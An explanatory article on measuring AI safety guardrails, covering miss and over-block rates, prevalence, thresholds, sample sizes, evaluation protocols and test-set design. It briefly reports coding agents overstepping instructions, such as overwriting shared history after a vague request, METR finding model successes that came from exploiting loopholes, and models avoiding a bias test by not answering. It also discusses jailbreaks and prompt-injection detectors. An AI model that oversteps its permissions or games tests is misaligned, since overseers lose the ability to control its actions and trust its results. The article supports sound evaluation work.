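# Evaluating AI safety guardrails: test sets, human review and performance drift

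## What a guardrail does and how its errors are counted

A guardrail is a filter that checks each user request to an AI system, or each reply from the system, against a policy (the written rules on what to block and what to allow), then allows or blocks it. Companies that run chatbots and coding agents add guardrails because a language model will sometimes answer a harmful request even after training to refuse it. A guardrail mistakenly lets some violations through and blocks some users who asked for nothing wrong, and a change that reduces one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Evaluating a guardrail means estimating how often it makes each mistake and on what kinds of case, then checking whether those rates still hold months after launch.

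### Where guardrails sit and how they work

Most guardrails check either the request sent to the model or the model's reply. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), also lists some that read the model's internal state while it works. A request filter saves computing because a blocked request never reaches the model, but it can't take the reply into account. A reply filter checks what the model produced, though some replies look harmless without the question they answer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to pair a request classifier with a reply classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply alongside the request while the model is still writing. Guardrails can also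 check text the user didn't type. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the checks cover stored memory, search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Agents need a further check because they run commands, and a command can delete a database without containing an offensive word. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail that judges a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It reads the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own commentary, so the agent's excuses cannot sway the verdict. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

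The simplest guardrails are fixed rules, such as lists of forbidden patterns or permitted operations. Claude Code, for example, uses a fixed list to allow file reads and text searches without calling a model. Such rules take almost no computation and behave predictably, but they match only the form of an item, not its meaning.

Most guardrails contain a safety classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to give an item a score or a verdict. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers including Meta's Llama Guard series, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, which covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Mistral, a French AI company, has offered a hosted model, Mistral Moderation 2, since March 2026. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

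A classifier of this kind learns its policy during training, so a new policy usually requires new training. A language model can instead receive the policy as text along with each item. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two downloadable models that reason from a developer's own policy to a verdict. TechInformed, summarizing OpenAI's technical report, notes that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can still do better on some complex risks, and that computing cost and delay limit always-on use of the reasoning models. Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes, combines the two approaches. It is a small trained classifier that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question in plain language.

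### The two errors

A miss is an item that violates the policy and gets through. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the agent decides to overwrite the project's shared history, and the guardrail treats the vague request as permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode, the classifier similarly recognized the dangerous action but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it.

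An over-block is a permitted item that the guardrail stops, such as a question about what a blood test result means. Users of Claude Fable 5 often encountered over-blocks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it considered helping with a biological weapon much worse than frustrating a user.

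How much an over-block disrupts the user's work depends on what the system does next. Some chatbots print a stock refusal. Fable 5 passes the question to a less capable model. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer route, so a mistaken block often leads to one retry.

The method in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) relies on the fact that a "safe" verdict can be wrong only as a miss, and an "unsafe" verdict only as an over-block. All the misses are therefore among the items the guardrail allowed, which normally far outnumber the items it blocked.

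Counting either error requires a reference label for each item, which is treated as the correct verdict and ultimately depends on human judgment. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and the guardrail's decision. For example, a service might handle one million exchanges a month, of which 0.5% violate the policy, with a guardrail that blocks 90% of the violating exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones.

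| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 4,500 (correct blocks) | 500 (misses) | 5,000 |
| Permitted by the policy | 9,950 (over-blocks) | 985,050 (correct passes) | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The literature calls the four cells true positives (correct blocks), false negatives (misses), false positives (over-blocks) and true negatives (correct passes). The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

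- Recall is the share of violating items that the guardrail blocks: 4,500 / 5,000 = 90%. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the remaining 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it blocks: 9,950 / 995,000 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of blocked items that really violate the policy: 4,500 / 14,450, or about 31%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 46%.

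People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of blocks that are mistaken. In the example, dividing the 9,950 over-blocks by the 995,000 permitted items gives a false positive rate of 1%. Dividing the same 9,950 by the 14,450 blocked items shows that 69% of blocks are mistaken.

### Why accuracy says little, and what prevalence does to precision

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The guardrail in the example gets 989,550 of a million right, an accuracy of just under 99%. A guardrail that allowed everything would have a higher accuracy, 99.5%, since it would be wrong only on the 5,000 violations.

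Real guardrails can also have high accuracy while missing most malicious prompts. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, tested 15 defences, including an older OpenAI moderation model, on 10,327 benign and 376 malicious prompts. The moderation model was 96.6% accurate but caught only 7.4% of the malicious prompts. Allowing every prompt would have been 96.5% accurate. The model was built for general content moderation, which may explain its low recall on jailbreaks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found the same pattern in models that predict whether an agent's upcoming actions are risky. When most of the recorded actions were harmless, the models missed many of the risky ones but their accuracy stayed fairly high.

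Precision has a different weakness. It depends on prevalence, the share of all traffic that violates the policy, as well as on the guardrail. If half of the example's exchanges were violations, the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate would give a precision of 99%. At 0.5% prevalence it is 31%, because 1% of an enormous harmless majority outnumbers 90% of a small violating minority. Psychologists know the failure to allow for this as the base-rate fallacy. In symbols, with prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F:

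precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*StepShield* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting agents that go beyond their instructions, and 8.1% of the cases in its test set are real violations. By the formula, a prompted language model with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate has a precision of about 60% on this test set. A set of pattern rules catches 86% of the violations but also flags 78% of the harmless cases, so only 9% of its alarms are real. At the running example's 0.5% prevalence, even the language model's precision would drop to about 8%.

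*PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a prevalence of 8%, based on estimates of the share of user queries in real deployments that are malicious. It acknowledges that this is only the closest available proxy for the misbehaviour by models that it studies. The 0.5% in the running example is also an assumption. On the same service, prevalence will be much higher under a broad policy that covers rudeness than under one confined to weapons.

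F1 has the same problem because it combines precision with recall. PolyGuard-8B was one of the best performers on prompts in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, with a miss rate of 9.6%, a false positive rate of 9.1% and an F1 of 91%. But 57% of the distinct prompts in that benchmark are unsafe. With the same error rates on the example's traffic, PolyGuard-8B would block about 90,600 harmless exchanges and 4,500 violations a month, and its F1 would be about 9%. Recall and the false positive rate don't change with prevalence, as long as the items within each class stay similar. It is therefore better to report those two rates and then calculate precision for the service's actual prevalence.

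### Moving the threshold

Most safety classifiers produce a score, and the guardrail blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Guardrails built on language models answer in words, but a score can still be computed for them. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guardrail adapted to a local linguistic context, derives the score from the probability the model assigns to the first token of its answer. Shieldstral is designed to produce a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the model's raw values for "yes" and "no".

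Lowering the threshold makes the guardrail block more of both harmful and harmless content. The middle row below is the running example. The rates in the other two rows are invented to show what a stricter and a looser setting of the same guardrail might do.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Misses | Over-blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strict) | 96% | 3% | 200 | 29,850 | 14% |
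| Middle | 90% | 1% | 500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| High (lenient) | 70% | 0.1% | 1,500 | 995 | 78% |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one catches 300 more violations but also stops 19,900 more harmless exchanges. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile can't be decided from statistics alone, because it depends on how much harm a violation does.

Some common methods for choosing a threshold set the relative weight of misses and over-blocks without stating it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold where recall minus the false positive rate is largest. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of either. In the running example, a point of recall is 50 violations and a point of false positive rate is 9,950 harmless exchanges, so the index in effect counts one miss as 199 times as bad as one over-block. That ratio might be too low for nerve agents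 and is surely too high for swearing. The same paper also considers setting the threshold just low enough to catch every known harmful item. This gives perfect recall on those items but doesn't guarantee that the guardrail will catch the next one, and a single harmful item with an oddly low score can lower the threshold for all traffic.

Many operators instead start by choosing how much harmless traffic they are willing to disturb. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their single classifier so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. The final version of their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. This flag rate is the share of all traffic that the guardrail stops, rightly or wrongly (1.4% in the running example). It can be measured without labels, but interpreting it requires some idea of how common violations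 are. If 0.5% of traffic violated the policy, a guardrail that flagged 0.05% could catch at most a tenth of the violations. Their policy concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where real violations are presumably far rarer than 0.5%.

Adding a second stage to a guardrail can also reduce over-blocks at the expense of more misses. In Claude Code's auto mode, a quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured over-blocks on 10,000 real actions by agents that its employees were using, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The first check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. With both stages, over-blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Because the miss rate was measured on only 52 actions, the 95% confidence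 interval for the 17% figure runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

A better classifier can improve the trade-off between false blocks and misses. After the broad launch of Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it, and reported in August 2026 that biology-related blocks had fallen by about 85%. Raising the threshold could have reduced blocks as much, but with more misses. The evidence that retraining did better than that is Anthropic's check that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring but doesn't give a miss rate.

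### Scores belong to particular data and a particular time

Results for Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, suggest that a guardrail's recall depends on the content it is tested on, so the 90% in the running example is not a fixed property of the guardrail. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of harmless items. On a test of malicious instructions aimed at agents, it caught only 54%, with a similar rate of false blocks (10%). The classifier had learned categories of harmful content, which transfer only partly to actions an agent should not take. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested it on prompts from finance, medicine and law, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%, as in the running example. Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of the violating prompts. At that recall, the service in the example would miss 3,225 violations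 a month instead of 500.

Usage evolves and adversaries adapt even when nobody changes the guardrail, so Sandoval and Topcu treat a classifier's agreement with the policy as a function of time. Drift is any change over time in the traffic, the policy or the surrounding system that can change the guardrail's error rates. A change in prevalence alone makes an old precision figure inaccurate. If violations in the running example fell from 0.5% to 0.1% of traffic, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged, precision would fall from 31% to 8%.

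## Writing the evaluation protocol before testing

An evaluation protocol is a document, written before testing, that sets out what the test will measure and which results will count as a pass. Without one, a team can look at the scores first and then choose the unit, labels or pass mark that makes the results look best. In its recommendations, *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic writes that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". The company says a safety evaluation essentially measures whether the model did the right thing with a specific input, while also accounting for the severity of the possible harm. For a guardrail, the protocol has to specify which inputs to use, what counts as right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

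Most published advice on protocols rests on experience. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gathered the advice in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from interviews and workshops at member firms, and it concedes that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), practitioners at the security company Pattern Labs, leave experimental validation of the guidelines in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* to future work. Official guidance is also new. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft about benchmark tests, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES, a network of ten governments (counting the EU as one), issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July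 2026, but the document excludes tests of safeguards. Anyone testing a guardrail therefore has to adapt advice that mostly concerns what models can do. The statistics of sample size are better supported because they follow from probability theory.

### What goes into the protocol

A protocol for the chat service in the running example, with its million exchanges a month, might contain these entries:

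| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On English-language traffic like October's, the guardrail misses under 5% of violating exchanges and blocks under 0.5% of permitted ones |
| Policy | Version 3.2 |
| Unit | One exchange (a request and its reply) |
| Configuration | Classifier version, threshold, all stages switched on, the chat model behind it |
| Error types | Six, with a number of items for each |
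| Reference labels | Two trained reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Release gate | At most 5 misses in 208 violating items and at most 16 over-blocks in 5,000 permitted items |
| Decision | The head of user safety, who did not build the guardrail |

A protocol starts with the claim the evaluation is meant to support, because that claim determines the rest of the design. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do, claims about how well safeguards hold and claims that one system beats another, since each needs a different test. If the claim is vague, readers may conclude more than the test measured. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats evaluations as laboratory experiments and notes that a model that can spot errors planted in published lab protocols may still be unable to help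 someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The problem is common. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring flaws in tasks and scoring that undermined the conclusions.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a precise claim. Claude Fable 5 assessed each of its own conversations for misuse. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Shortening this to "catches 78% of misuse" would overstate the result, because the figure excludes misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

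The protocol specifies the policy version because the same verdict can be right under one version and wrong under the next. For example, blocking a question about laboratory technique is correct under a rule that forbids it, but is an over-block if a revised rule allows it. Reviewers who label by the old rules while the guardrail follows the new ones will mark correct verdicts as errors.

If the protocol doesn't specify whether to count errors per message or per conversation, the reported error rate can vary by an order of magnitude. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1% of harmless messages. If its mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). A developer could truthfully report either figure. The choice of unit also affects the count of missed violations, since a violation spread over several messages may not show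 in any one of them.

The configuration covers everything that could change a verdict, including the threshold and any other safeguards that are running. Testing only the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, for example, would have greatly overstated its over-blocks. For claims about deliberate attacks, the configuration also includes the attacker's effort. On a set of simulated cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. OpenAI concludes that a safeguard test should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. NAAIMES puts more weight on keeping conditions comparable between systems, although it accepts that a fixed prompt can understate what a model can do. I expect a guardrail evaluation to need both a fixed set of items to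 compare versions and an adaptive attack to support any claim about determined adversaries.

The protocol lists error types because an overall score can be high even when the guardrail misses every item of one type. If that type makes up 5% of the violating items and the guardrail catches all the others, recall is still 95%. The types are listed in advance because a team that picks them after seeing the results can group the items so that no group looks bad.

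If the protocol doesn't state where the reference labels come from, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between the guardrail and the labels is the guardrail's error or a labeling error. Using the same language model as both guardrail and LLM judge is especially risky, because the judge will tend to approve mistakes it would have made. In its criteria for research grants, Anthropic asks applicants to calibrate automated graders against expert labels and report the agreement, to consider scoring with a different model from the one being tested, and to read a sample of transcripts by hand.

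### Keeping tuning data out of the test

A threshold looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Suppose a team sets the threshold just low enough to catch all 60 of its violating items. A test on those items will show no misses, but the threshold will miss an average of one in 61 new violating items from the same source, or 1.6%.

Choosing the best of many versions distorts the measured miss rate more. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a guardrail's instructions on the same 100 violating items, and every wording has a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring wording will typically miss only about five items. The team would then report a miss rate of about 5%, half the true rate.

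The usual remedy is to split the items before any tuning. The team adjusts wording and threshold on one part as often as it likes, then runs the final version once on the other. Martin (2026) offers tools for tuning in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, and warns how hard it is to improve a score "without fooling yourself". NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has gone further with a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, though it starts with models that interpret images.

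### How many items are enough

A guardrail can miss nothing in a test and still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n violating items is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, a guardrail has just under a 5% chance of missing none of 299 items. A test of 299 items with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%, while a test of 60 items with no misses shows only that it is below about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same limits and is a quick way to check other people's claims.

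A gate that allows no misses will also reject many good guardrails. The table gives three tests that each establish a miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence. The last column shows how often a guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass.

| Violating items | Misses allowed | Chance that a 0.5% guardrail passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% |

Calculating these chances beforehand is a form of power analysis, which NAAIMES recommends for judging whether a test has enough items. The team must also fix the number of items in advance. If it keeps drawing new samples until the guardrail passes on one, a bad guardrail is more likely to pass by luck.

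When a test finds misses, an exact interval gives the range of true miss rates that fit the result. The standard method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works directly from the binomial distribution. If a guardrail misses 2 of 100 violating items, the upper end of the 95% interval is 7.0%, the miss rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of two or fewer misses. The lower end is 0.2%, the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of two or more. The textbook approximation, 2% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. That range includes impossible negative rates and makes the guardrail look safer than the data justify. When there are no misses, the approximate interval contains only zero.

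Exact intervals are conservative, so they are often a little wider than necessary. A report should also state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided. The 299-item figure uses a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval splits that 5% between the two ends, so it takes 368 items without a miss to bring the upper limit below 1%.

All of this assumes that the items are drawn independently from the traffic the claim is about. Thirty harmful requests in ten paraphrases each make 300 items but hold much less information than 300 separate requests. Running 60 items five times isn't equivalent to testing 300 items either, although it shows whether the guardrail's verdicts are stable. NIST's AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items, and estimates the latter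 with a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it gave more precise estimates than current techniques. The method is less useful when a guardrail has made only two mistakes or none.

A claim about each error type needs its own sample. If a test set contains 60 violating items of each of ten types and the guardrail misses none, the data show that the miss rate is below 0.5% for that mixture, but only that it is below 4.9% for any single type.

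In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that about ten well-chosen items could recover a model's score on several of them, at 1–3% of the usual cost. This works because models that agree on a few informative items tend to agree on the rest. The method works well for comparing models, but so small a sample is likely to miss rare failures. Even if a guardrail catches all of ten randomly drawn violating items, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

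### Comparing two guardrails

A team that wants to replace a guardrail should run the old and new versions on the same items. Suppose the old one misses 40 of 400 violating items and the new one misses 28. If these were results from two separate samples, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −0.9 to 6.9 percentage points, and the new guardrail might be no better. Lining up the verdicts item by item gives a clearer answer:

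| | New one blocks | New one misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old one blocks | 356 | 4 |
| Old one misses | 16 | 24 |

The two guardrails agree on 380 items, so only the 20 on which they disagree can show which is better. The new one is right on 16 of those. If both were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 in either direction would have a probability of 1.2%. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. The paired interval for the improvement runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

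The team needs to make the same comparison on permitted items, since a guardrail can catch more violations just by blocking more of everything. If the test has changed since the old guardrail was evaluated, the old scores can't be compared with the new ones. OpenAI cites the example of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, which re-evaluated models after expanding its task set and moving to new testing software.

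### Setting the release gate

Gekker and colleagues advise starting with the decision the evaluation will inform and agreeing on thresholds while designing the test. A dispute at that stage takes some time to resolve. Once the results are in, everyone knows which decision each proposed threshold would lead to, and a launch date may depend on it.

For a guardrail, the limits can come from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that each miss costs the example service $40 in investigation and repair, and each over-block costs $1 in lost business. These prices are invented, but they allow a comparison of the three threshold settings from the previous section:

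| Setting | Misses | Over-blocks | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 29,850 | $37,850 |
| Middle | 500 | 9,950 | $29,950 |
| Lenient | 1,500 | 995 | $60,995 |

The middle setting is the cheapest, and it remains so as long as a miss costs between about 9 and 66 times as much as an over-block. The service therefore doesn't need to know the exact ratio. But the middle setting may still be unacceptable. If the service can bear at most $10,000 a month from misses and $5,000 from over-blocks, it can allow 250 misses and 5,000 over-blocks. With 5,000 violations and 995,000 permitted exchanges a month, that means a miss rate of at most 5% and a false positive rate of at most about 0.5%. None of the three settings meets both limits, so the service has to improve the guardrail, add another safeguard, or have the person responsible relax a limit and record the decision.

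Each limit then becomes a maximum error count in the gate. A guardrail that misses at most 5 of 208 violating items has a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and one that blocks at most 16 of 5,000 permitted items has a false positive rate below 0.5% with the same confidence. The service could instead require no misses in 59 violating items, which establishes the same 5% limit with less labelling. But a guardrail with a true miss rate of 2% would pass this smaller test only 30% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger one.

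Some harms, such as those from help with a nerve agent, can't sensibly be measured in money. A policy that covers both weapons and insults therefore needs a separate, much tighter limit for weapons, and probably tests by outside experts.

Each type of error needs its own limit because a system can avoid one type entirely by always making the other. Some of Anthropic's models once scored 0 for bias on BBQ, a test for social bias, and Anthropic took this for progress. It learned that the models weren't answering the questions at all only after one of the test's developers asked whether they were.

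A combined score such as F1 avoids that trap but makes the trade-off on the team's behalf. In terms of counts, F1 is twice the correct blocks divided by the sum of twice the correct blocks, the misses and the over-blocks, so one miss weighs exactly as much as one over-block. Since F1 also shifts with prevalence, a different test set can reverse the order of the three settings:

| Setting | Miss rate | F1 on live traffic (0.5% violating) | F1 on a half-violating test set |
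|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4% | 24% | 96% |
| Middle | 10% | 46% | 94% |
| Lenient | 30% | 74% | 82% |

F1 is higher for the lenient setting on live traffic but higher for the strict one on the balanced test set. Neither ranking accounts for the harm a miss causes.

Combined scores are still popular for comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that uses five evaluations to measure how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. An index like this can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but a release gate needs the separate rates behind it. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers similarly argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an AI agent and that the draft focuses too narrowly on capabilities.

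### What an outsider needs to see

The most detailed reporting standard comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but most of its checklist carries over to guardrails. Combined with OpenAI's list and the statistics above, it suggests that a report should give:

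- the claim, the policy version and a few example items with their verdicts;
- the exact guardrail version and threshold, and which other safeguards were active;
- the number of items of each error type, where they came from, and whether anyone had used them for training or tuning;
- who or what produced the reference labels, and how often the labellers agreed;
- the raw counts of misses and over-blocks, with intervals and the number of runs;
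- the release gate, the date the team fixed it, and any later change;
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

Raw counts let a reader recalculate every rate, interval and F1 score for a different prevalence, which is impossible when a report gives only "97% accuracy".

Some details, such as the items that got through, would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving these out of the public report, showing them to an independent body and printing a statement from that body. They also note that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could satisfy the whole standard and still have run a poor evaluation. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how they checked that the result was valid. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated from the scores that the model could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. After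 human reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting loopholes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

An outsider also needs to know how independent the evaluators were. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, begin by disclosing that their review for METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

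## Building a test set that covers different kinds of error

It is safer to work through the policy and note how a guardrail could get each clause wrong than to list error types from memory, because a list from memory will mostly contain failures the team already knows about. The team can arrange the possible errors in a grid, where each cell is one kind of case in one setting, such as a veiled threat in a long Spanish conversation. It then collects test items for the cells, starting where a mistake would do the most harm.

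### Drawing up the grid

The team first splits the policy into clauses that a reviewer could apply one at a time. "No threats or harassment" becomes two clauses, since a guardrail may handle threats well and harassment badly. For each clause, the team lists the ways a guardrail could miss a violation or wrongly apply the clause to permitted content.

Suppose the example service forbids threats of violence but exempts fiction, unless the story threatens a real person. The list might begin like this:

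| Kind of case | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open threat | "I'm going to break your legs on Friday" | Block |
| Threat without a violent word | "Lovely house. Old wiring, though. Sleep well" | Block |
| Violent word used harmlessly | "My sister will kill me if I forget the cake" | Allow |
| Threat quoted in order to report it | "He wrote 'I'll break your legs'. Who do I tell?" | Allow |
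| Exception applies | A villain in a short story threatens the hero | Allow |
| Exception is cancelled | The same story, with the user's real neighbour as the hero | Block |

Teams easily forget exceptions, and models handle them poorly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations, at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies contain rules that the conversation clearly breaks or follows, plus distractors that share its topic but don't apply. The middle level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one. The hardest policies use invented concepts throughout, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at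 the hardest. Identifying every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to block, so these figures don't translate into miss rates. But the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is a good reason to give exceptions and conditions their own rows.

The team then crosses these rows with the format of the item, the group of people affected and the language.

The format of an input can greatly affect whether a guardrail catches a violation. Mozilla.ai, a company that develops open-source AI tools, tested ten detectors of indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables, while PIGuard caught 96% and 94%. The harmless items in this test were ordinary prompts rather than emails or tables, so a detector that flagged every table would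 have looked excellent. A grid avoids this problem if it includes both permitted and violating items in every format.

A team can test whether a guardrail treats groups of people differently by changing only the group named in a sentence. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for hate-speech classifiers, fills the same templates with seven groups. One classifier correctly classified 35% of the items about women, compared with 69–74% for each of the other six groups. A second was least accurate on items about disabled people, at 37%.

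A test set translated into another language will have gaps, and a native speaker has to add tests for failures that exist only in that language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), for example, extended the suite to ten languages but left out the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that double as slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. It also had to adapt the misspelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

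### Choosing which cells to fill

The grid quickly becomes too large. Crossing eight clauses with six kinds of case, four formats, three languages and seven groups of people gives 4,032 cells. At 50 items per cell, the team would need more than 200,000 items.

A team can start by writing one plain violation and one similar but permitted case for every clause, in the service's main language and format. These items are quick to write and show whether the guardrail gets a clause wrong altogether. The team can then rank the remaining cells by a rough estimate of harm: the number of violations a month, times the share the guardrail probably misses, times the cost of a miss. Suppose each miss costs $40. If the service receives 200 threats a month that build up over long conversations, and the guardrail misses half, they would cost $4,000. If it also receives 2,000 crude insults a month, and the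 guardrail misses 2%, those would cost $1,600. The threats in long conversations should therefore come first, even though they are a tenth as common. The estimates may be far off, but they only have to put the cells in a reasonable order. Harms too serious to price, such as help with a weapon, go to the top regardless of frequency.

Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, can cover the rest thinly. Testers choose cells so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, such as every language with every format and every kind of case with every group. In the example, 336 cells are enough. Three items per cell give a test of about 1,000 items, with roughly 336 in each language and 252 in each format. That is enough to detect that the guardrail is weak in one language, but not that it fails only on quoted threats in Farsi documents.

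Serious clauses need many more items, because even if the guardrail misses none of 50 items, its miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The report should list the cells the team left empty, or readers will assume the test covered them.

### Logged traffic and past incidents

The service's logs contain the phrasing, typing errors and mix of topics that the guardrail will have to handle. But they contain few violations. If 0.5% of exchanges are violations, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 50. If one error type makes up 1% of violations, finding 50 examples requires reviewing about a million exchanges, which is a month of the service's traffic.

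Teams often build a test set by searching the logs for keywords or collecting what the guardrail blocked. A keyword search can't find violations that avoid the keywords, and a set of blocked exchanges contains none of the violations the guardrail missed. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) warn in *Learning from the Worst* that such methods can substantially bias what a dataset covers. They also cite a review of 63 public datasets of abusive language, 27 of which came from Twitter, so a classifier could do well on many of them and still perform poorly on text from other sources. Logs also contain personal data, which the team must remove or protect.

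Nobody can dismiss test cases drawn from past incidents as hypothetical. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reports of AI failures and kept 68 conversations for which enough of the text was public. They then wrote a corrected version of each by changing only the AI system's replies, which gave them 136 items, half of them safe.

Incident reports overrepresent failures that make news. In almost 90% of the incidents, the main harm to the company was to its reputation, which Le Jeune and colleagues say is partly because they relied on public reports. More than a third involved misinformation, which a guardrail's policy may not cover. A company's own incident records are less skewed towards failures that drew publicity, but they still include only failures that somebody noticed. Incidents are therefore more useful for finding rows missing from the grid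 than for estimating how common the failures in each row are.

### Items written by experts

Experts can write items for cells that have no examples in the logs. The model for this approach is HateCheck (2020). At the time, researchers mostly scored hate-speech classifiers on data from the same source as the training data, where a classifier could do well by associating certain words with hate speech. To build HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues borrowed functional testing from software engineering, in which each small set of test cases checks one behaviour.

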